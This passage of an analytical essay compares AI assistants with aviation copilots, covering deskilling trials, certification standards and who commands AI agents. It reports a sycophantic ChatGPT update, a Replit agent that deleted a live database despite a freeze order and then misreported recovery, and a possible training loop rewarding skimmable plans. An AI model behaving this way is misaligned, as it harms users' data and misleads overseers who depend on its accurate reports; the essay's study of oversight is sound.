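Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's figures on merged code to argue that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers by mid-2026. This is his own opinion, which some colleagues dispute, and it assumes that the new code is as good as the old. The first trial's more lasting result is probably that experts are poor judges of how much an assistant helps them. In the follow-up, many preferred not to work without one. Pilots who would rather not fly by hand must still show an examiner that they can.

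Doctors tend to make the opposite mistake and use too little of the assistant's help, as they did in the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomized study of clinical consultations, AI improved physicians' answers modestly but left them below the best models working alone. Physicians who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their answers. Including all of them would have raised the physicians' scores above the assistant's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the pair did not clearly beat the AI alone.

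These results are a problem for the copilot comparison even where it fits best, with a qualified person in charge. That person can reject bad advice, but on some tasks she may now reject good advice more often.

### People who ask because they can't do the task

A patient at home with a swollen ankle lacks the training that equipped the physicians to judge the advice they ignored. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Germany, none of them medical professionals, a description of a real patient's symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. The table shows how often they chose correctly.

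| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases for a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Cases to treat at home | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

Ada helped, but ChatGPT did not help overall. Both tools' improvements in emergencies look large but could be due to chance. The clearest difference is in the cases that people could have treated at home. Most participants already wanted to see a doctor about these, and ChatGPT made them more likely to. This error is fairly safe, but it uses appointments that someone else may need.

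The trial used ChatGPT from March 2024, and participants read one prepared answer without being able to ask follow-up questions. A current model in a real conversation might do much better. A single comparison also can't show why Ada did better. A narrow tool may suit laypeople, or Ada's advice may simply have been right more often.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. One thought ChatGPT could answer better because it "has more background knowledge than I do". People consult doctors for the same good reason, but it also means that the person can't judge the answer. When the advice was confusing, some people decided to see a doctor quickly. The researchers compare the layperson's role to that of a supervisor who makes the final decision. In a cockpit the captain has that role, but here it belongs to the person who knows least about the problem, so it is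 sensible to leave the decision to a doctor when in doubt.

The errors such a person would have to catch are not especially rare. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports on a physician review of 888 answers from four chatbots. The physicians rated 5% of the best chatbot's answers unsafe, and 13% for each of the two worst. Companies have since released better models, so the rate may well have fallen. But at 5%, someone who asked 20 questions would get one unsafe answer on average.

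Telling an untrained user to check the output does little good unless checking means asking somebody qualified. It would help more to make the assistant more accurate, or better at recognising when to send the user elsewhere, though this would make it more like a reliable appliance than a copilot.

### Learning with the assistant switched on

Many users hope to become qualified by doing the job, as first officers do on the way to becoming captains. An AI assistant may make this harder, even though it helps with the work.

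Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution if they asked. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which supported the research and sells an assistant of this kind. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an assistant. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned this skill by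 making more errors and fixing them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants handed it all the coding and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own methods, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

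*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial that found the same pattern. About 1,000 school students practised mathematics, some of them with a GPT-4 tutor. Compared with students who never had AI, those who used the basic version of the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it.

The earlier evidence was about doctors losing skills they already had, but a learner may never acquire the skill at all. Neither the learner nor the employer will necessarily notice, because the assisted work looks fine. Airlines avoid this by making trainees fly without the automation while an instructor watches. The supervision matters because people may use the help even when told not to, as 35% of those told not to use AI did in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study.

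### What aviation offers a passenger

An untrained person occasionally ends up in charge of an aircraft. In May 2022, the pilot of a small Cessna fell ill over Florida, and a passenger who had never flown an aeroplane landed it safely at Palm Beach with radio instructions from an air traffic controller who was also a flying instructor. This is probably the closest that flying comes to a layperson using an AI assistant, because the person at the controls relied on someone else's knowledge, but no airline would plan to operate that way.

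Some small aircraft have Garmin Autoland, a system designed for this situation that leaves the passenger with almost nothing to decide. The passenger can press a button to start it, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A screen and a recorded voice keep the people on board informed. According to NewsNation's *Autonomous system successfully lands plane at Colorado airport*, the system takes full control and reports its route and planned landing to air traffic controllers. An award citation quoted in King Air Magazine calls it the first certified autonomous system designed to land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention.

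Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver lost cabin pressure, and the system switched itself on. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that two pilots and no passengers were aboard. Both pilots were conscious. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aviation magazine Flying attributes this decision to the complex flying conditions and says that the pilots monitored the system as it landed. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft's operator praised the pilots for their "exceptional judgment" (Thurber, 2025).

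The first emergency landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test, but it didn't involve the untrained passenger the system was built for. Two qualified pilots were watching and could have taken over. One landing is also very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

Autoland's design is still a useful comparison. Its makers assumed that a passenger couldn't check anything, so they gave the system one job, tested it on that job, and had it make the decisions without her, including which airport to use. In contrast, an AI copilot for a layperson usually offers help with almost anything and leaves the decision to the user.

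However, assistants can't handle most requests the way Autoland handles a landing. Everyone on board wants to land safely, but two patients with the same illness may reasonably want different treatments, and neither would want a machine to choose for them. Landing is also a much better-defined task than drafting a will. The approach would suit narrower jobs, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

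### Whether users should need a licence

One objection to requiring a licence is that most uses of AI aren't much like flying. A poor recipe from an assistant, for example, only makes dinner disappointing. A licence would also exclude many of the people who gain most, including students, who shouldn't have to wait for a model's help until they no longer need it. Shen and Tamkin review studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less experienced or less skilled workers tended to benefit more than others. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without.

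This objection seems right about a general licence, and aviation supports it. In the United States, anyone may fly a single-seat ultralight aircraft without a licence or medical certificate, as long as they fly by day and keep away from towns. The rules get stricter as a pilot puts more people at risk.

But a conversation with an assistant can move from a recipe to a child's allergic reaction in one message, while an ultralight stays an ultralight for the whole flight. The user may not notice that the stakes have changed, because noticing takes some of the knowledge they lack. The least skilled also don't always gain. Shen and Tamkin's review includes one exception, a study of small business owners in Kenya. Advice from GPT-4 improved results for the stronger businesses and made them worse for the weaker ones, perhaps because the better owners could tell which advice to ignore.

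Governments could require training instead of a licence, and the European Union does, though less firmly than it once did. Article 4 of its AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use such systems sensibly. Since *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, companies have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the regulation, the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones.

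The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls the result a binding obligation of means. EU governments had wanted a voluntary arrangement, and the European Parliament something more prescriptive. Under the final text, a company that runs a reasonable course has probably met its duty even if some employees learn nothing from it. A pilot's simulator check is close to the opposite, because she has to show the authorities that she can do the task, however many hours of instruction she has had.

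The duty also applies only to staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, not to someone using Copilot at home. AI literacy is closer to a type rating than to a licence. A course can teach an accountant that assistants invent sources, but it won't teach someone who doesn't know accounting to spot a wrong depreciation schedule.

Employers could test that directly by asking people to do a sample of the work with the assistant switched off. There is some evidence that such tests pick out the right people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody enforces limits on AI. Ordinary users whose practice records showed more signs of leaning on AI improved more slowly, but there was no such link among users who had reached elite contests. One explanation is that qualifying without AI had screened out people who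 used it in place of practice. The study was observational, so talent could also explain part of the difference. Still, an unaided test is an easy way to distinguish between two programmers who hand in equally good assisted work when only one could have written it alone.

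## What changes when the AI model has not been certified?

If an AI model has not been certified, no one outside the company that built it was required to confirm that it was safe for a specified job before people started using it. Users must judge for themselves how far to trust it, mostly from its answers. This hardly matters for a lot of office work, but no airline could install cockpit equipment on that basis.

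### Licensed people and certified equipment

Aviation authorities use quite different methods to license pilots and certify equipment. An examiner can't inspect a first officer's brain, so he watches her handle an engine fire in the simulator and reasonably assumes that someone who can do that can also read a chart. To certify equipment, the authority examines how the manufacturer designed it as well as how it behaves.

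An AI assistant has no licence or certificate. One pilot whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a captain can talk to a young copilot to set expectations, and asked how an AI would "tell how good it is". A chatbot can answer that question fluently, but its answer may be wrong.

Taken literally, the copilot comparison suggests licensing the model, which would mean giving it an exam. One advantage is that examiners can give a model the same exam a thousand times, and again before each release, which they couldn't do with a first officer. But examiners can draw conclusions from a person's exam because people mostly fail in familiar ways. Language models are less predictable, and those in AeroCopilotBench often left out a step they had completed in another run of the same task. A flaw in a model can also affect every user at once, whereas a first officer's bad habit affects only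 the flights she is on. These are decent reasons for treating the model as equipment, as aviation authorities do.

### How equipment gets its certificate

An altitude alerter sounds a chime as the aircraft nears the altitude the crew selected. The manufacturer first states this intended function. It must then show that the device performs the function and creates no unacceptable hazard, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

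Next, engineers ask what would happen if the chime came late, at the wrong altitude, or never. They put each failure into one of five classes by how bad its effects could be, and failures with worse effects have to be rarer. The table gives the targets from American and European guidance for large airliners and the matching software levels in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

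| Effect of the failure | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major: a much busier crew, perhaps some injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
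| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

DO-178C gives software a level but no failure rate, because software doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code causes the same failure every time certain circumstances arise and has no effect otherwise. So the standard specifies how much work the developers must do and what evidence they must produce.

The developers write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, write code that meets those, and test it. They also record how these are linked, so that an inspector can trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its tests. One requirement for the alerter might be to sound the chime 1,000 feet before the selected altitude. The tests would try heights just above and below that point.

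At the stricter levels, the developers also measure which parts of the code their tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, it may do something nobody asked for.

The certificate covers the design that the authority examined. A manufacturer that changes the software must work out what the change could affect, redo that part of the evidence and get the new version approved.

### Three billion hours

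Tests alone can't show that a catastrophic failure is rarer than one in a billion flight hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ at one in a billion, T is about three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. If the system failed once during the test, T would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

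Engineers avoid this problem by using what they know about the design. Suppose an aircraft has two separate channels that do the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Showing that one channel meets its 100,000-hour rate takes only about 300,000 hours of testing. But engineers have to establish independence from the design, for example by giving the channels separate power supplies and wiring. Two copies of the same software aren't independent, because they contain the same mistakes.

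Testing for rare failures is in some ways easier with AI assistants than with aircraft. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 was seriously harmful, a company would need about 30,000 test answers with no such failure, which is affordable. An assistant that answered 100 million questions a day at exactly that rate would still give 10,000 harmful answers daily. It would also give three billion answers in a month, so a popular assistant builds up more experience than any aircraft type ever will.

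Somebody has to recognise the model's failures. An airliner crash is public, but a person who receives a wrong answer about a drug may never find out it was wrong. The test questions also have to resemble what people really ask. If an update changes the model's behaviour, the old results may no longer apply.

Demanding a failure rate of one in a billion from an AI copilot merely because it has an aviation name would be unfair, since no human first officer comes close to that rate. Airliners are safe because pilots and equipment compensate for each other's failures, and an assistant could be useful in such an arrangement even if it made mistakes fairly often.

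### Where a language model stops fitting

The certification process fails at the start because a general-purpose assistant has no bounded function. Lazarus (2026) makes this point in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, writing that "a diagnosis is not a runway" in response to doctors who hope AI will soon handle diagnosis as smoothly as an airliner's automatic landing system handles fog.

He goes too far if he means all of medicine, since regulators do approve narrow medical AI, such as the colonoscopy tools. But his argument holds for a chatbot that will discuss any symptom. Even narrow systems can be difficult to certify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the framework proposed by EASA, the European regulator, offers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into evidence about the model.

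A hazard assessment requires a stated function because the harm from an error depends on the task. If an assistant suggests the wrong greeting for an email, nobody is hurt, but if it gives the wrong dose of insulin, somebody may die. An engineer who had to rate the assistant for every possible use would have to assume the worst one. She would more likely ask the manufacturer to choose a narrower function for it.

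Tracing requirements to their implementation is harder still, because developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line, and no code specifies when to agree with a user and when to object. The FAA describes the links between the two as "broken" in learned systems. It gives the example of a network with thousands of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), while large language models have billions.

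Measuring which parts of the software the tests reached doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nearly every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage is useful evidence for ordinary software, but it is almost no help in judging whether a neural network contains unwanted behaviour.

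Updates are a more manageable problem. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It regards learning AI as a research topic. Most assistants are closer to learned AI, because the developer trains a version and then releases it. However, the FAA expects a new safety case for each version, and AI companies release new versions often. An assistant can also behave differently while its weights stay the same, if the company rewrites the instructions included in every conversation.

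An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an example of changed behaviour reaching the public. OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and went along with them even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said its usual tests had looked good and the small number of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and did not announce it because it expected people to notice little difference. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models already prohibited sycophantic behaviour.

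An aviation inspector would have looked for this missing test, since even level D software needs a test for each of its main requirements. OpenAI could not have traced the flattery to particular weights, but it could have linked its written rule to a test and run that test before every release. The aviation practice of testing each requirement could therefore work for language models, even though tracing code does not. OpenAI later said it would treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release.

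### What the aviation authorities say about AI

The FAA's roadmap states that "AI cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". Nadella drew the opposite contrast. One of the FAA's guiding principles is to avoid personifying AI, and its roadmap even avoids speaking of trust in AI.

The FAA objects to talk of an electronic colleague mainly because it makes a shift in responsibility easy to miss. When a machine takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task moves to the machine's designer. The FAA also worries that pilots will expect the machine to go wrong in the way a person would. Both arguments also apply to offices. An employee who thinks of an AI assistant as a junior colleague may expect it to sound hesitant when it is guessing, as a junior colleague often would.

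The FAA adds that pilots cannot "reason or negotiate" with a system containing AI. This is less true of language models, because people often argue chatbots into changing their answers. But the SycEval results suggest that a model may also give up a correct answer under pressure, so persuading it is weaker evidence that the user is right than persuading a colleague would be.

EASA is more comfortable with the idea of a machine partner. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels:

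- Level 0 gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person to take in information or make a decision.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts by itself while cooperating with a person who oversees it.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

If the scheme covered offices, an assistant that drafts a letter would be at about Level 1, and Microsoft's Autopilot agents would be nearer Level 3. A copilot in the aviation sense is closest to Level 2, which EASA has called "human-AI teaming". The two authorities therefore disagree about the language, but they agree on much of the substance, including that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk.

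EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, the first of two planned stages, and the consultation was to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the industry was still waiting for EASA's responses and for the second proposal, which will cover particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has called "black box" systems unsuitable. It would be hard to argue that today's language models are not black boxes.

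Separately, EASA (2026) released draft guidance in June that covers Level 3 for the first time, along with systems that learn by trial and error. Its 2024 guidance had left large language models for later, and the September paper still lists them among emerging technologies for discussion. Neither authority seems to have finished a method for certifying large language models.

For now the authorities are starting with jobs in which an error does little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only outside software levels A and B, and only if the developer has trained it in advance on labelled examples. In the United States, the FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on how to show that a small neural network meets the rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude and the pilot decides whether to use it, so they put it at level D. (Cofer, one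 of the paper's authors, works for Collins.)

This is a modest task for an AI in a cockpit, much closer to an instrument's than to a first officer's. Collins still had to describe the conditions in which the network would operate, the data and training behind it, and its test results, even though the network was only one component of a larger system.

The industry standard that would make such agreements routine is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D. They also report that the FAA has doubts about how much the draft concentrates on the development process and would like more evidence about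 the finished system. Evidence of that kind matters for language models because they are much easier to test than to explain.

### What AI assistants have instead

The most common substitute for certification is the system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what problems it found. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, described work with more than 100 outside testers. A card like this is good evidence that the company ran certain tests on a certain version. But the company chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough, and the card goes out of date as the model changes. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch.

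A model card also doesn't cover every product that other companies build on the model. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, an error may occur because the search found the wrong contract. Aviation handles this by assessing equipment again as part of the aircraft that carries it.

System cards improve after failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included measurements of sycophancy. Aviation has improved in much the same way, usually after more serious failures.

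Outside evaluators are more independent. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested some models before release. They mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or acting without human control, and their findings can be valuable even to people who never use the model. The evaluators don't vouch for the model's advice on tax or contracts. They have also generally depended on developers for access, and they can't block a release the way an aviation authority can refuse a certificate.

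Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the models and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models also have to evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model, which is something like the power to ground an aircraft. But no official has to approve a model before its release, and meeting these duties doesn't show that it is fit for any particular job.

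The Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems are more like certification because they apply to a particular use. From 2 December 2027 they will cover AI used in areas such as employment and education, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but companies will assess their own systems in most of these areas. Civil aviation stays mostly under its own rules.

### A certified aircraft can still be dangerous

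The Boeing 737 MAX is the obvious example of why certification should not be trusted too much. The FAA certified it in March 2017, but two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software function that the Lion Air captain had fought without knowing what it was.

The mistake was in the hazard assessment, and tracing the code would not have caught it because the software met its requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and counter it within seconds. That rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor at a time. Boeing also made the function more powerful late in development, and the FAA learned of this only in fragments. Boeing employees did some of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

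The Boeing case is a serious failure of certification, but it doesn't strengthen AI companies' position. Boeing assumed that a trained person would notice the machine's error and correct it in time. Sellers of AI copilots assume the same about users, many of whom have no training. EASA now tells other authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong.

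Certification did at least give the authorities a way to act. They grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and made Boeing change the software before the planes could carry passengers again. The FAA was slow to ground them. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix there could be as many as 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

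A better objection to certifying assistants is that it would be disproportionate for most of what they do. Drafting an email doesn't require software that has been shown to meet 71 objectives. Requiring approval for every new version might have kept the flattering update from the public, but it would also delay corrections to known faults. OpenAI reduced the flattery within days by changing the model's standing instructions, whereas Boeing's repair took well over a year.

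Aviation regulation is mostly consistent with this objection. A frozen seat-back screen doesn't affect safety, so its software can be assigned level E, for which DO-178C sets no requirements. The FAA warns against undue burdens on low-risk uses of AI, partly because companies need experience with these before they attempt harder ones.

EASA suggests a test for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should have approval that matches the risk. By this test, Nadella's idea of a first draft is a reasonable answer to the lack of certification when the user knows the subject and checks the whole draft. A lawyer who reads every clause against her own notes could manage with an uncertified assistant. If she only skims the draft because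 the last fifty were fine, she is relying on unchecked output, and under EASA's test the assistant should have approval.

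## Who is in command when an AI assistant does the work?

The user is usually in command formally, but her actual control depends on whether she can tell what the assistant is doing and stop it in time. She normally can when it drafts an email, but mostly can't when it works as an agent while she sleeps.

### What the law means by command

The US Code of Federal Regulations defines the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, holds the right ratings for the aircraft, and has been designated "before or during the flight". Because the designation can be made during the flight, command can pass to the first officer if the captain collapses. The code's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* also allows the pilot in command to break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, though the authorities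 can ask for a written report afterwards.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives an airline captain full authority over the other crew members' duties, whether or not she holds the certificates for their jobs. This helps the copilot comparison a little, because it means a person can command an expert without matching the expert at everything, though the captain must still be able to fly the aeroplane.

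The captain shares responsibility with the airline. The same rules make the airline responsible for "operational control", meaning authority over starting, conducting and ending a flight. The word "copilot" brings to mind two people in a cockpit and leaves out the airline.

The legal definition doesn't mention instruments or controls, presumably because every cockpit has them. An AI assistant's user may have neither, so four questions are worth asking about her. Did someone settle beforehand that she is in charge? Does she have the authority to decide, including to refuse? Does she have enough information to judge what the assistant is doing? Can she step in before harm is done?

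### An email, a long coding job and a night's work

Suppose an account manager asks an assistant to draft an email telling a client that a delivery will be late. Nobody has formally put her in charge, but the email goes out under her name, which has nearly the same effect. She decides when to send it and can take an hour to review it if she likes. But she may not have all the information she needs. If the assistant took the new delivery date from a file, she has to open the file to know whether the date is right. Provided she does, she is about as fully in command as she could be.

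Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to move an online shop to a new payment system. It works for three hours, rewriting files, running tests and occasionally asking permission to run a command. She still has authority over the work because she started it and can reject the result, but she has a much poorer view of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its changes of plan, all of which arrive faster than she can read. They cite research in which experienced developers coped by trusting the agent to follow its plan and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss problems that nobody thought to check for.

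A programmer can usually undo an agent's changes to code, because programmers keep old versions, but other actions are harder to undo. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then wrongly reported that he could not restore it. Lemkin was in charge and had given a clear order, but he lacked accurate information and a way to stop the deletion. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which probably gave its users more control than any sterner instruction to the agent could have.

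An office agent that works overnight, such as Microsoft's relaunched Autopilot, has a named person responsible for it, so responsibility is clearer than it was with the email. That person can also limit what the agent may do. But she can't see what it is doing or intervene between midnight and seven, so her command consists almost entirely of what she decided before she went to bed. If she has told it to ask before important steps, it has to wait for her, which is sensible for a supplier's contract but removes part of the reason for leaving it on.

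Aviation has begun to deal with something similar in drones, though captains don't command airliners that way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* requires even a small drone to have a designated pilot who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. For drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, the FAA has proposed moving responsibility for compliance from individual pilots to the organisation that operates the drones. Pilots would no longer need a traditional certificate, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, but the operator would have to train its staff and employ a supervisor for overall safety and coordinators to monitor individual flights. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, before its contents were public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

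The office equivalent would be a company that takes responsibility for its overnight agents and pays someone to watch them as they work. This would be absurd for an agent that sorts email, but reasonable for one that can move money.

### When the assistant flies and the user monitors

If an assistant writes a report and a person checks it, the assistant does the work of the pilot flying and the person does the work of the pilot monitoring. Most people who hear "copilot" picture the reverse, with the human flying and the machine helping.

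Saying that the human has become the checker isn't much of a criticism of an AI copilot, because that reversal doesn't by itself take command away from the user. A captain stays in command while she monitors, and the 1994 accident study found tentative evidence that crews may be safer that way.

The copilot metaphor misleads here because a captain who lets the copilot fly one leg flies the next, whereas a user who has an assistant write a report may never write another. The captain also has instruments that show when the aircraft leaves the agreed path, but nothing shows the user that the assistant has left out a paragraph it should have included.

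In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), Sarkar, Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft, worry mainly about missing or badly chosen content. They think developers know how to reduce plain factual errors, for example by having a model look facts up or use a calculator for arithmetic. But most office work has no right answer. A summary can be free of errors and still stress the wrong points, leave out an awkward one, or annoy its readers with its tone.

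People tend to accept the first thing that is good enough. If an AI draft has no obvious mistakes, many users will take it as it is, and work that used to take many small judgments will take one quick one. Sarkar and colleagues describe such work as on autopilot. They also cite studies in which people using AI tools produced more uniform work, and in which an opinionated model shifted its users' opinions. They argue that as machines produce more of the material, the human job becomes "critical integration", which means deciding whether and how to use AI for a task, then judging and refining what it produces.

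This is "autopilot" in the everyday sense. In aviation, pilots still choose the altitude that the autopilot flies to, but these users have stopped choosing. That is a more serious loss of command than missing a wrong number, because a user who never decided what the summary should stress can't tell when it stresses the wrong thing.

Sarkar and colleagues built a prototype that tries to prevent this when people use a spreadsheet to pick a shortlist. The AI suggests up to five criteria, with a short critique of each that points out a weakness or an alternative. In their example, a woman choosing deliberately bad films for a family evening can edit the criteria after reading the critiques. They had not yet tested whether the critiques made anyone think harder. Their optimism about factual errors looks premature, since lawyers have kept filing invented citations.

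Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that an agent can take too many possible paths for anyone to test them all in advance, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. Companies give this job to the user, who is also trying to get her own task done. Mitchell and colleagues write that this "oversight degrades the overseer". The user faces a stream of requests for permission and gradually stops reading them, which they call "approval fatigue". She also does less of the underlying work, so she loses the skill she would need to judge the requests.

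They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including their approvals. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour plans that are confident, simple and easy to skim, which are also the plans a tired user is least likely to question. This can happen without any developer intending it, because it is easier to measure whether a user approved a plan than whether they reviewed it carefully.

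The slogan seems too strong. People lose skill because they let the machine do the work, and overseeing is just what remains for them to do. Someone who oversaw an agent one day a week and did the job herself the other four would probably stay competent. Much of the evidence also comes from self-reports or from people using chatbots, and the colonoscopy studies, which measured skill most directly, had conflicting results on whether any loss lasts. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and haven't shown it happening.

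They consider the objection that people will adapt to AI assistants, just as people learned which search results to trust. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. This reply is good for agents, but less so for an assistant that only drafts. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They answer that a tired person doesn't read explanations closely either, and that explanations can be wrong.

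Their more practical suggestions include having the user record her own view before she sees the agent's, letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work before asking for review, and sharing long jobs between several overseers. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. The last suggestion would be hard to follow in most offices, where the person checking the agent's work is also the one who wants it finished quickly.

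### How often people simply approve

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. Mitchell and colleagues have no approval rates of their own.

Users who approve nearly every request may still be reading them carefully. If an agent makes 100 requests and three are dangerous, a careful user approves 97 and a careless one approves all 100. Their approval rates differ by only three percentage points, although the careless user has allowed three dangerous actions. A high approval rate mainly shows that most requests are harmless, which is also why people stop reading them.

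Earlier figures from Anthropic, published in February 2026, suggest that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, much as a pilot monitoring does. This is encouraging if it's right, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems users missed.

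Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, reported in January 2026 that 96% of the developers it surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to their project. Sonar has an interest in this result, and some of the unchecked code was presumably trivial. Still, the survey suggests that distrust alone doesn't make people check.

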